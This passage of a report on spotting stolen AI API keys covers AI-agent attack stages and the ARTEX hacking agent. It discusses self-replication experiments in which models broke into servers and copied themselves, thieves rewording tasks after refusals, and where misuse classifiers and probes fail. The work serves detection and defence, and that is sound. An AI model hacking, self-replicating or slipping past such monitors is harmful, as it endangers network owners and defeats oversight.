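The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the spies behind the 2025 campaign against about thirty organisations, used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several low-risk accounts used more techniques. GTG-1002 was unusual because its agent carried out one stage after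 another with little human help. ATT&CK has no entry for that, so a detector that only checked for ATT&CK techniques would miss it.

All 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic left out banned accounts it knew too little about. If it detects malware more easily than lateral movement, malware writing will look more common than it is. The published figures also don't separate attackers using their own accounts from thieves using a customer's. They also don't give the share of each account's requests that was malicious, which a provider would need to set the share of off-profile requests its detector should expect after a theft.

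### Reconnaissance

Reconnaissance means finding out which machines a target has on the internet and what software they run. In model traffic, it appears as lists of outside hosts, ownership records for domain names, and scan output, which is long, repetitive text full of addresses and software versions. The model replies mostly with short commands.

The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) gives some recent examples. ARTEX is an open-source hacking agent that attackers have used since at least August. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude and GPT models, although attackers mostly chose cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI recorded intruders using ARTEX to guess the names of folders on a website by sending over 500 requests, to look up who owned internet addresses, and to test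 what a cloud credential allowed them to do.

In the website case, the model can start the whole search with one command, and the agent's program can then return all the results at once. The victim's website may therefore receive 500 requests while the provider sees only a single command and a long tool result.

Input length is often a better clue than the number of requests. An agent usually resends the whole conversation with each step, so its inputs keep growing. Alfano and colleagues trained their misuse probe on 52,387 agent sessions, nearly half of which contained something harmful. The median session was about 18,600 tokens long and the longest about 221,000. Inputs of that size would be very unusual for a dental booking assistant but normal for a software company whose programmers use agents all day.

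For such a company, the provider would have to check whose machines the requests are about. Engineers mostly scan their own company's systems, so the same few domain names recur in their requests. If the requests on a key had only concerned one company's servers, and then began to include scan results for a hotel chain, a foreign ministry and a bank, the change would be hard to explain innocently. This check is less useful for security firms, which get new clients all the time.

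Reconnaissance is also the stage where a misuse classifier helps least. Anthropic classes scanning publicly accessible systems as "low-risk dual use", a category of activities that defenders perform more often than attackers. It expects to allow many such requests to Claude Fable 5, though it still blocks a large share as a precaution. A thief's scanning could easily be among the allowed requests, unless the provider also knows that the customer whose key was stolen never scans anything.

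### Exploit writing

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability, for example to run a command on someone else's server. Requests for help writing one contain details of the vulnerability, such as its catalogue number, the affected software versions, and the faulty code. The model writes a first attempt, which usually fails when the agent runs it. The agent then sends the error message back to the model, which changes a few lines, and this cycle can repeat dozens of times.

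Exploit writing and ordinary debugging follow the same cycle, so the repetition alone is weak evidence of an attack. A programmer stops when the program no longer crashes or when it passes its tests, whereas someone writing an exploit may be trying to cause a crash, or may stop when a command runs on a machine that should have blocked it. A classifier has to process several rounds together to detect this difference, because any single round may look like a routine repair.

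Anthropic treats exploit development as "high-risk dual use". Security professionals do it every day, but Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block it until the company has better ways to restrict access to vetted users. Anthropic classes fixing a known vulnerability as benign, so the same vulnerability report could appear both in a request it means to allow and in one it means to block.

The rules on which security requests are blocked change between models. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic later allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A security firm that switched from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 might have far fewer requests blocked, even though its work had not changed. A provider that includes blocked requests in a customer's baseline would have to measure their normal rate again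 after each such change.

### Inside a stranger's network

Once an attacker is inside a network, the tool results contain things that few customers would send to a model, such as other people's passwords, lists of a company's staff and machines, and the contents of its databases. In one or more ARTEX intrusions, attackers listed over 110,000 entries from a directory of users and computers. They also checked which Windows machines lacked a particular security product.

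GTG-1002 shows how these steps can follow one another. Its agent ran on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. After breaking in through a public web server, the agent found internal administration pages and databases, collected private keys and access tokens, and used them to reach other parts of the victim's cloud. It then compressed tens of thousands of the victim's records, and a person directed the final download.

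Credential reuse is probably the most distinctive part of this sequence. A password appears in one machine's output, and a few requests later the model puts the same password into a command for another machine. An honest administrator's agent may do this too, but normally with machines that have already appeared in the customer's traffic.

Data theft may be hard to see in the traffic. A single command can copy an entire database to the attacker's server without the data passing through the model. The provider would receive the command and perhaps a line giving the file's size. A detector triggered only by a huge increase in tokens would miss the theft.

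### The FBI's marks of an automated attack

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (5 December 2026) gives three general signs of attacks by AI agents, which the FBI calls "super intelligence". The agents make decisions faster than people, quickly alter failed requests, and use newly discovered credentials.

The notice is for organisations under attack, so it describes what they would see on their own networks. A model provider would see the same activity in the traffic to and from its model. Fast decisions would appear as new requests within seconds of each tool result, perhaps all night. An altered request would appear as an error message followed by a slightly different command, and a newly discovered credential would appear as the reused password described above.

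Speed and quick repairs are also typical of legitimate agents. They can help a provider notice that an agent has taken over a key previously used by a person, but on a software company's key they are almost no evidence of an intrusion. Using new credentials is more specific to intruders.

The FBI lists more specific signs of ARTEX, including bursts of requests to several online services, new account names created within seconds, numbered file names, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label a program uses to identify itself to a website. Names like these might also appear in the commands that pass through a model, and a provider could search for them with very little computing. But the FBI warns that attackers change the identifying labels after the first stage of an attack and include reassuring words such as "authorized".

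The notice also lists about a hundred internet addresses, with instructions for organisations to check each one before blocking it, because cloud companies may since have reassigned it to someone harmless. A provider that found one in its records would need to be just as careful.

### Self-replication

Self-replication means an AI agent makes a working copy of itself on another machine. When a provider hosts a model, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay on the provider's machines, so a thief with an API key can't copy them. The thief's agent can copy only its own program and instructions, and each copy needs a machine to run on and a working key.

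RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, divides self-replication into four parts. The middle column below is an inference about what each part would involve for an agent running on a stolen key.

| Part of self-replication in RepliBench | Likely requests from an agent on a stolen key | Honest customers with similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the weights | Copying the agent program and its instructions instead | A programmer moving software to a new server |
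| Obtaining computing power | Opening cloud accounts, passing identity checks, renting machines or breaking into them | A company whose service is growing |
| Copying itself onto the new machine | Installing the program there and supplying a key | An engineer who automates installations |
| Staying there | Restarting after a shutdown, collecting spare keys | Anyone running a service that must not stop |

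Most of these requests look harmless one at a time. Several in the same session would be more suspicious if the key had never been used to run a command before, especially if they included the search for spare keys.

Models have become much better at the component tasks of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tested models on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models were better at getting money and machines than at copying themselves and persisting on a machine. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought models at the time were unlikely to complete the whole process in the real world.

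In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al.) tested the whole process at once. An agent had to break into a server, find the login details there, copy a model and an agent program onto it, and start the copy. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81%. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6%, and GPT-5.4 in 33%. These hosted models could not copy their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model anyone can download.

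A smaller downloadable model, Qwen3.6-27B, did copy itself. From a single instruction, it spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The researchers had given each target one easy vulnerability and no defences, and had told the agent where to find the target. Each target also had the powerful graphics processors that a model needs, which few servers on the internet have. A real attacker's success rate would probably be much lower.

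The provider of a hosted model sees the break-in and the installation when the model makes a copy like the one Claude Opus 4.6 made, but it may have no later chance to notice the copy, which runs on the victim's machine and doesn't need to contact the provider. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors, new model-serving programs and network scanning as warning signs, but these would be visible mainly to the machine's owner or its cloud company. The files in the test came to about 119 gigabytes, and none of them had to pass through the hosted model.

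If the copies of a self-replicating program still depend on the hosted model, the provider can see requests from all of them. The same instructions would arrive from a growing number of machines, on one stolen key or several. An honest company that expands its service also sends requests from more machines, but with instructions that the provider has seen from it before.

Refusals are another possible sign. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 runs, and Opus 4.6 refused 4 of 40. After a refusal, a thief might send the same task again with a different justification, and few ordinary customers have reason to do that repeatedly.

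In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released a self-copying agent into an isolated virtual network. Individual attacks often failed, but surviving copies kept trying difficult targets until one succeeded. The worm's model ran on a single graphics processor, so no model provider would have seen its traffic. An agent can also spread without breaking into machines. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes EternalSeedBox, which pays for a commercial server in Bitcoin each time it copies itself.

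All these results come from systems that researchers built and ran. Recorded attacks provide evidence only of separate steps. ARTEX intruders started new cloud machines with powerful permissions, created login keys, and added credentials to the victim's existing applications. These steps give an intruder lasting access, but they don't show that an agent was copying itself. In its December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute found no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. That is only partly reassuring when a key is stolen, because the thief can instruct the agent to replicate.

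### Misuse classifiers and probes

A misuse classifier can be a second language model that reads the text. Alfano and colleagues tested three such models, giving each a written policy on hacking and asking it to rate the harmfulness of each part of a session from 0 to 100. Acting on lower scores catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. Anthropic accepted this trade-off with Fable 5, whose classifiers have a wider "safety margin" and so block more requests that are probably harmless.

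A probe instead uses activations, the long lists of internal numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. It combines some of these numbers with a running summary of the session to produce its harm score. The probe Alfano and colleagues built has about 350,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a language model has.

To train the probe, the researchers divided sessions into chunks that each contained one request, action or explanation. A language model then answered a series of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless. If the answers were inconclusive, the chunk got no label. Labelling chunks instead of whole sessions trains the probe to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it.

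In one artificial session, a user described a job as routine work after a customer left, then asked the agent to overwrite a billing database so that nobody could recover it. The probe flagged both the request and the agent's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3, the text-reading model used for comparison, flagged neither.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past the safeguards of Beam, the model they were protecting. Of all attack attempts, 8.27% had succeeded without the probe, and only 0.56% both succeeded and went undetected with it. At least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 kinds of misuse. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not have adapted to it.

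The probe's false alarm rate depends heavily on the kind of work a customer does. At one setting, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions and 5.73% of 750 harmless requests about computer security. The rate was about ten times as high for the security requests, even though a long programming session gives the probe many more chances to make a mistake than a single request does. If a provider relied on this probe alone, its false alarms would mostly affect security customers.

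Kimi K3 did better on those security requests. It flagged 2.93% of the harmless ones and caught nearly as many harmful ones as the probe (75.5% against 78.7%). Neither kind of detector is clearly better in every case.

Probes can also fail on traffic unlike their training data. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short texts did not work reliably on long ones. This is a serious weakness for detecting stolen keys, because an attacking agent's sessions can be very long. The probe that Alfano and colleagues trained on long sessions also became less accurate as sessions grew, but it still outperformed the alternatives they tested.

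### The same request from two customers

According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful uses in its high-risk class differ in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. Neither can be determined from the text of the request, because a thief can also write "I have permission to test this system."

One solution is to ask customers in advance whether they do security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* blocks fewer requests from people who prove their identity and describe their security work. It has three levels, for defence, penetration testing, and testing critical systems such as power grids. Companies that buy through Anthropic's API get this access only in the workspaces they choose. Hacking requests would then be more suspicious from a company's other workspaces than from its approved ones.

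The program also restricts API keys, which makes it less useful to thieves. The two higher levels require companies to turn keys off. The defence level allows keys that expire within seven days, but will ban all keys from 15 December 2026. After that, a stolen key will no longer give a thief the looser safeguards, although a stolen login session still might.

Many honest customers are not in the program. A teaching website whose students write their own prompts can't yet get approval for that product, and a programmer who tests the company's own website twice a year may never think of applying. For these customers, the provider has to rely on past usage. Each of these invented pairs shows the same request with a different customer history.

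| Request | Ordinary for | Suspect for |
|---|---|---|
| List every public server belonging to this hotel chain | A security firm that examines a new client's servers each month | A dental chain's booking assistant |
| Explain why this exploit for a 2021 vulnerability crashes | A university course that sets the same exercise every autumn | An accountant whose key only ever reads invoices |
| Check which of these 4,000 passwords still work | An identity company that checks leaked passwords for its clients every week | A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions |
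| Install this agent on twelve new machines and restart it if it stops | A software company that does this with every release | A translation service that has never used a command-line tool |
| Compress this customer database and send it to another server | A backup company | A newspaper that uses the model to check spelling |

Knowing this history, the provider can set a classifier's threshold lower for the accountant than for the university.

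Past usage shows what a customer usually does, but it can't show that a particular job has the target's permission. If a thief takes a security firm's key, the scans, exploits and stolen passwords all look like the firm's normal work. The targets change, but they also change whenever the firm gains a client. Penetration testers normally write the client a report at the end of a job, and Anthropic accepts a redacted one as part of the evidence that a small firm does this work. If a firm usually asks the model to help draft these reports, the provider might notice a run of break-ins with no report afterwards.

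## What do model providers disclose about their own detection?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon monitor their AI services for misuse, and each has published something about how it does so. None is known to have described a system that compares the subjects of an API customer's requests with those of the customer's past requests. Most of the methods they describe look for content that would be suspicious from any customer. The closest thing to a baseline profile is the alerts that the cloud companies offer their customers, which mainly cover spending and access.

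Model providers may do more detection than they disclose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on one of the company's strongest models, summarises an internal document and leaves out details that could help attackers. Any provider has a good reason not to tell thieves which changes in usage trigger an alert, so its silence about a method is weak evidence that it doesn't use that method.

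### OpenAI's cybersecurity checks

OpenAI publishes fairly detailed rules for API customers whose traffic looks like hacking. It grades its models by how much they could help an attacker, and adds automatic monitoring to those graded High or Critical. Astra is graded Critical, as is GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security specialists.

If a customer's suspicious traffic passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to these models while it reviews the activity. The customer's requests then return an error. OpenAI gives no figures for the thresholds and doesn't say whether they differ between, for example, a dental chain and a security firm. It says it is still adjusting the system, which may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

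If a customer sends a separate safety identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. The rules don't cover a customer who normally sends identifiers but whose suspicious requests lack them, which might happen if a thief is using the key. They also don't mention suspending a single key or project, although that would often be enough to stop a thief. A company could therefore lose access for all its keys because one was stolen.

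For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI applies the same thresholds and also acts on individual requests. If it classifies a request as suspicious, it may return an error, sometimes partway through an answer. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day suspension ends.

OpenAI's older checks, which it currently enforces for biology and chemistry, give the customer more warning. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. It ends the organisation's access to GPT-5 only if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. For a single user, it may first delay the answer while it runs another check. If it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. The warning email could alert the owner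 of a stolen key before OpenAI ends access, but only if the thief was sending high-risk biology or chemistry requests.

### From accounts to requests, and back

A check can judge each request alone or also consider the account's earlier activity. OpenAI has changed its public position on this several times. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) listed repeat behaviour among the factors in the company's enforcement decisions. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and began sending high-risk traffic to a weaker model. Customers could get the stronger model back by proving their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, which explains this arrangement, also announced a plan to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases.

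OpenAI still used account-level checks in June 2026, when it told users of GPT-5.6 that either the content of a request or a high volume of recent risky requests could trigger an extra check. If the volume triggered it, the check might run on every request from the account for a while, even those unrelated to hacking, and new risky activity could extend that period. OpenAI's list of safeguards for the model, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, includes "account-level signals".

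By July, OpenAI's help article *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* no longer mentioned account-level checks, and it didn't say whether the company had stopped using them. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described stricter treatment for accounts it assesses as higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use hacking requests it would normally answer, and the monitoring takes in more context. So OpenAI now checks both requests and accounts.

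A provider can consider an account's history without keeping a baseline profile. The June rule counted risky requests, which a security firm sends every working day. A thief who used the dental chain's key for a little reconnaissance might send too few to reach the threshold, even though ten such requests would be very unusual for that customer. OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides that an account is higher risk. It could be comparing the account's activity with its normal usage, but these documents don't show that it does.

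### Signs that someone else is using an account

OpenAI comes closer to describing such a comparison for people who log in to ChatGPT. Its *Why am I receiving a ‘Suspicious Activity Alert?’* lists three kinds of trigger: logins from unexpected places or devices, sudden spikes in activity or changes to settings, and more simultaneous sessions than usual. Recognising a spike requires some idea of earlier activity. But OpenAI advises users to change their password and log out of all devices, which would do nothing about a stolen API key. It doesn't mention keys there, or any change in what the user asks about.

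OpenAI does look for stolen accounts in another way, according to its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). It checks possible misuse against threat intelligence (information about known attackers) to identify "potential threat actors or compromised accounts". It runs this check offline, after the model has answered. The check could catch a thief whose machines or methods investigators already know, even if the requests look ordinary, but not a thief they have no information about.

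OpenAI also looks for leaked keys, even if nobody has misused them yet. In a forum thread titled *API key disappeared from my account*, an OpenAI employee wrote that the security team routinely disables keys it finds in public. Some owners didn't get an email about it. This can help protect keys in public code if OpenAI finds them before thieves' bots do, but not keys stolen from a private machine.

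Customers are responsible for comparing a key's usage with their own normal work. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* advises them to review their usage "to see if it aligns with your team's work", and to replace the key if they think it has leaked. This manual baseline comparison depends on someone looking, which METR's staff took three weeks to do.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

A customer can also tell the provider in advance that it does security work. This declaration serves as a kind of baseline from the customer's first day, when there is no past traffic to learn from. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* introduced a program for such customers.

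Applicants to the program, now called Daybreak, may have to describe their organisation, its security expertise, and their planned defensive work. They also state which OpenAI organisation or workspace they will use. OpenAI then approves them for one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, gives access to specialist models, and is normally open only to organisations. Applicants may not use either tier to serve their own customers, which excludes the unpredictable mix of requests a public chatbot would bring.

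Approval loosens the safeguards only in approved projects where the owner of the API organisation has switched Daybreak on. The owner can't switch it on for the default project that every organisation starts with. With some newer models, the customer must also ask for the looser safeguards in each request. As with Anthropic's approved workspaces, hacking requests from any of the customer's other projects would therefore be more suspicious.

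OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses the declaration to look for theft in this way, or whether it compares an approved customer's traffic with the work described in the application. It leaves at least some of this checking to customers, advising those whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each of those actions against the approved scope.

A declaration is also much less precise than a profile learned from traffic. A firm approved for penetration testing has declared nearly everything a thief would want to do with its key. The Astra system card lists compromised trusted identities and work outside an approved scope among the threats OpenAI plans for. The vetting can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and asked their owners to reapply.

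Since October 2026, individual members have had to protect their logins with a physical security key. To protect API keys for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires an address allowlist, which specifies the internet addresses a customer's requests may come from. Projects with zero data retention must also set up Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests.

OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that the company rejects requests from addresses not on a customer's list, even if the key is valid. A list holds up to 50 addresses or ranges, and changes take up to 15 minutes to take effect. A project's own list replaces the organisation's. An allowlist is generally optional for models other than GPT-6 Cyber.

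The allowlist is in effect a baseline profile with one feature, the address a request comes from, and no tolerance for deviation. It stops a copied key at the thief's first request and needs no statistics, but it only suits customers whose programs always run from the same addresses. It doesn't restrict logins to the website where the customer manages the account, so it doesn't protect against someone who steals an administrator's session.

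A rejected request is useful evidence. If someone uses a valid key from an unlisted address, either the customer has moved a program and forgotten to update the list, or the key has been copied. OpenAI's guide describes the error the sender receives but doesn't mention any alert to the key's owner.

### Anthropic's classifiers and investigators

Anthropic also uses both automatic checks and people. Its classifiers examine individual requests and can block them, as with Claude Fable 5. Its investigators examine whole operations. They link accounts that belong to the same group, ban them, and use what they learn to build new automatic detection.

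Anthropic traced daily pro-Russian radio content, part of an influence campaign in the Central African Republic, to an account run by a Russian speaker in Bangui. The investigation began with a tip from outside researchers at the All Eyes on Wagner project. Anthropic removed the account, then built automatic detection for similar operations based on how this one had behaved. This method uses a profile of an attacker rather than of a customer's normal usage, so it would help against a thief who worked like one Anthropic had already caught.

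Anthropic is less open about how it finds stolen keys. Its report explains how the influence campaign was discovered, but not how anyone noticed the stolen key that attackers used for about three weeks. Its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which mentions monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, is the most direct statement on stolen credentials from any of the five companies. But "abnormal" could mean unusual for that customer or for customers in general, and only the first would require a baseline profile for each customer.

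In 2026, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on the accounts of Claude users whose login sessions had been stolen, according to Paubox, a company that sells secure email. A thief had copied the sessions using malware that was already on the users' devices, probably from unofficial downloads. The malware included several common programs for stealing passwords and sessions, such as Vidar and Lumma. Anthropic signed the users out, which made the stolen sessions useless. It also removed their saved payment cards to prevent further charges and refunded unauthorised ones. It then emailed the users, and the case became public when some of them posted the email.

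The case is encouraging because Anthropic noticed the thefts, whereas METR had to discover for itself that it had been stolen from. However, Anthropic has not disclosed how many accounts the thief took over, what the thief did with them, how long the thefts went on before it noticed, or what looked suspicious. It could have been a login from a new country, an unusual purchase or a change in the conversations, and only the last would involve the customer's normal use of the model. The thefts also involved login sessions, which are easier to profile than an API key shared by a company's servers because a session usually belongs to one person on one or two devices.

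### Alerts from the cloud companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run their own checks for misuse of the models they host. Like OpenAI's account-level checks, their checks can take repetition into account. For example, Microsoft's system for its OpenAI service considers how often and how severely classifiers flag a customer's prompts and answers. This again measures how bad the traffic looks, regardless of who the customer is.

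The same three companies also offer customers alerts that do compare current activity with the customer's past activity. The table describes these products as of 2025, and some details may have changed since.

| Company | Product | What it compares with the past |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cost Anomaly Detection | Spending |
| Amazon | GuardDuty | Who sends commands to the customer's cloud, from where, and of what type |
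| Google | Cost anomaly alerts | Each project's spending |
| Google | Security Command Center | Whether a long-inactive software account suddenly uses AI services, or an account uses them from a new place |
| Microsoft | Cost Management | Each day's spending, against about 60 days of history |
| Microsoft | Defender for Cloud | The volume of requests to an AI service, and the addresses, software and login methods behind them |

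Among the disclosed methods, Microsoft's Defender alerts come closest to comparing model use with a normal baseline. One alert triggers when the volume of requests doesn't fit a service's history. Another triggers when requests start to come from unfamiliar addresses or software, as they would if a resale service got hold of a customer's key. Microsoft warns that legitimate changes can also trigger this second alert.

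None of the comparisons in the table covers the subject of the requests, so these alerts would probably miss the dental thief unless the thief's address or software was new to the account.

Spending alerts can also be slow, because billing records take time to arrive. Microsoft's alerts ran 36 hours after the end of each day. A thief who started just after midnight would have had about 60 hours before the alert, and at the rate METR lost money, the theft would have cost about $70,000 by then. These alerts go to the customer, who must set them up beforehand and read them.

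### Detection rates

None of the five companies is known to have published its detection rate for stolen keys, its false alarm rate for legitimate keys, or how long detection usually takes.

Providers' published figures don't measure stolen-key detection. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate measures how well the model resists tricks, and it would be the same whether the sender had paid for the key or stolen it. OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it doesn't separate honest customers from attackers, so this isn't a false alarm rate.

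A provider would have similar trouble measuring its own detection rate for stolen keys, because the thefts it misses don't appear in its records unless the customer reports them. It could get a partial answer by planting keys for thieves to find, as the Stony Brook researchers did, and counting how many its detector flagged. It would first have to give those keys a realistic history of honest use, so that the detector had a baseline for comparison.

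| Practice | Status | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Judging individual requests | Disclosed | All five companies use automatic classifiers, though not on every model or for every customer |
| Suspending customers for suspicious hacking traffic | Disclosed by OpenAI, except for the thresholds | Suspends an end user if the customer sends identifiers, and otherwise possibly the whole organisation |
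| Using an account's recent record of risky requests | Partly disclosed | OpenAI described such a rule in June 2026 and now treats some accounts as higher risk; Microsoft considers how often it flags a customer |
| Disabling keys that leak in public | Partly disclosed | OpenAI does this routinely, but hasn't said how quickly |
| Noticing hijacked logins | Partly disclosed | OpenAI lists the triggers for ChatGPT alerts; Anthropic ended hijacked sessions without saying what gave them away |
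| Looking for stolen credentials in business traffic | Partly disclosed | Anthropic looks for signs of them; OpenAI checks possible misuse against threat intelligence |
| Comparing spending or access with the customer's past | Disclosed, as a service for customers | Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer alerts |
| Comparing the subjects of API requests with the customer's past | Not known to be disclosed | No company has described such a system |
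| Detection rate, false alarm rate and detection delay for stolen keys | Not known to be disclosed | No published figures |

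## How many alarms are false?

A detector that relies only on unusual usage would probably raise far more false alarms than true ones, because thefts are rare. Checking the flagged requests for signs of hacking removes many of the false alarms, but it does little to prevent them when an honest customer has just started security work. No model provider is known to have published error rates for detecting stolen keys, so the closest measurements come from experiments on people's typed commands, their logins, and public collections of text.

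### The base rate

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 keys, and thieves are using 100 of them today. (All figures for this provider and its customers are invented.) In one day, its detector flags 90% of the stolen keys and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. That gives 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. About 11 in 12 alarms are therefore false, which is a precision of about 8%.

Most people would guess a much higher precision, because they think about how rarely the detector makes a mistake and forget that thieves are using only 1 in 10,000 keys. Statisticians call that share the base rate, and they call the error of ignoring it the base-rate fallacy.

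In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the idea to computer security. He started with a medical test that gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive.

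Axelsson then imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, it would produce two true alarms and about one false one, so its precision (the share of alarms that are true) would be about 66%. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, precision would be about 2%. He also cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which he took to suggest that most people would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

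Axelsson admitted that his example fits stolen identities less well, since an impostor probably leaves traces in many more log entries than a quick break-in does. A model provider can therefore make false alarms rarer by waiting for more evidence, such as a whole day's requests, before judging a key. But thefts are still rare, as the table shows.

| Change to the invented example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
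|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| The detector catches every stolen key | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The false alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Thieves are using 1,000 keys | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| Thieves are using 10 keys | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth raises the precision almost sixfold, while catching the last ten thieves hardly changes it. The last two rows matter because nobody knows how many stolen keys are in use on a given day. A provider therefore can't predict its precision from the detector's error rates alone, but it can measure it by investigating its alarms.

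Even at a false alarm rate of 0.1% a day, about 30% of honest customers would get at least one false alarm in a year if the alarms occurred at random.

### Adding a check on content

The provider can pass each alarm to a misuse classifier. If the classifier confirms 80% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, 72 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. Precision rises from 8% to 88%, but the detection rate falls from 90% to 72%. The 18 thieves missed at this stage would include people using the key for homework or role-play.

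The 88% is too optimistic because it depends on the classifier's mistakes being independent of the detector's. If an honest customer launches a security product, for example, the new requests don't fit the customer's baseline profile and also look like hacking, so both tests wrongly flag them for the same reason.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 false alarms come from customers like this, and the classifier confirms 70 of them. It also confirms 1% of the other 900, or nine. The provider now has 79 false alarms and 72 true ones, so precision is 48%.

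As OpenAI acknowledges, and as the probe that Alfano and colleagues built showed, real classifiers do flag some honest security work.

A second check may also discard more true alarms than the example assumes. In the simulated company that Canale studied, a language model that reviewed alerts removed 90% of the false ones but also dismissed 31 to 44% of the real attacks among them. At those rates, the invented provider would keep 50 to 62 true alarms and 100 false ones, for a precision of roughly 35%. Canale's model read computer logs, so a classifier that reads prompts might do better or worse.

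### Using the customer's history to judge a request

A provider can do better than apply the same two tests to everyone. Bayes' rule shows how much a particular request should raise its suspicion of a particular customer:

odds of theft after the request = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds that any given request comes from a thief start at 1 to 10,000, and one in five of a thief's requests asks for help with a certain kind of exploit. The likelihood ratio for such a request is the probability that a thief would send it, divided by the probability that the customer would.

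| Customer | Share of the customer's own requests that are of this kind | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft after one such request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration-testing firm | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Software company that sometimes tests its own website | 0.001 | 200 | 2% |
| Booking assistant | 0.00001 | 20,000 | 67% |

The request is the same in every row. It is no evidence of theft when it comes from the testing firm, because the firm sends such requests as often as a thief does. The same request from the booking assistant raises the odds of theft from 1:10,000 to 2:1. A misuse classifier that ignores the sender would give all three requests the same score.

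Further evidence multiplies the odds again. If the booking assistant's request also came from a network address that is ten times as likely with a thief as with the customer, the odds of theft would rise to 20 to 1, a 95% probability. For the testing firm, the same address would raise the probability of theft to 0.1%. To reach even odds for that firm, the provider would need evidence other than the request's content with a combined likelihood ratio of 10,000.

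The booking assistant's 67% probability of theft depends on estimating how often its normal requests ask for an exploit. That rate, 0.00001, is hard to estimate for several reasons, one of which is that the provider needs enough history. If the provider has seen 100,000 requests from the assistant and none asked for an exploit, an estimate of about 1 in 100,000 is reasonable. After only 1,000 such requests, it can't justify an estimate much below 1 in 1,000, which lowers the probability of theft to 2%. Including history from similar booking assistants would help.

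The classifier's mistakes also weaken the evidence of theft. If it wrongly labels one booking request in 10,000 as exploit writing, honest traffic will contain about eleven times as many requests with that label as real exploit requests. The label's likelihood ratio then drops to about 1,800, even if the classifier never misses a real exploit request, and the probability of theft drops to 15%.

The hardest problem is that a provider can't tell from a customer's past usage what the customer is about to start doing. Suppose that for every booking company whose key a thief is using, another has just begun honest security work with similar requests. Then such requests alone can't raise the probability of theft above 50%, however many arrive. Ten exploit requests in a row fit both explanations equally well, so a provider that multiplied ten likelihood ratios of 20,000 would become almost certain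 of theft without justification. To go above 50%, it needs evidence that distinguishes a thief from a new product, such as an unfamiliar address or an answer from the customer.

### Experiments with impostors

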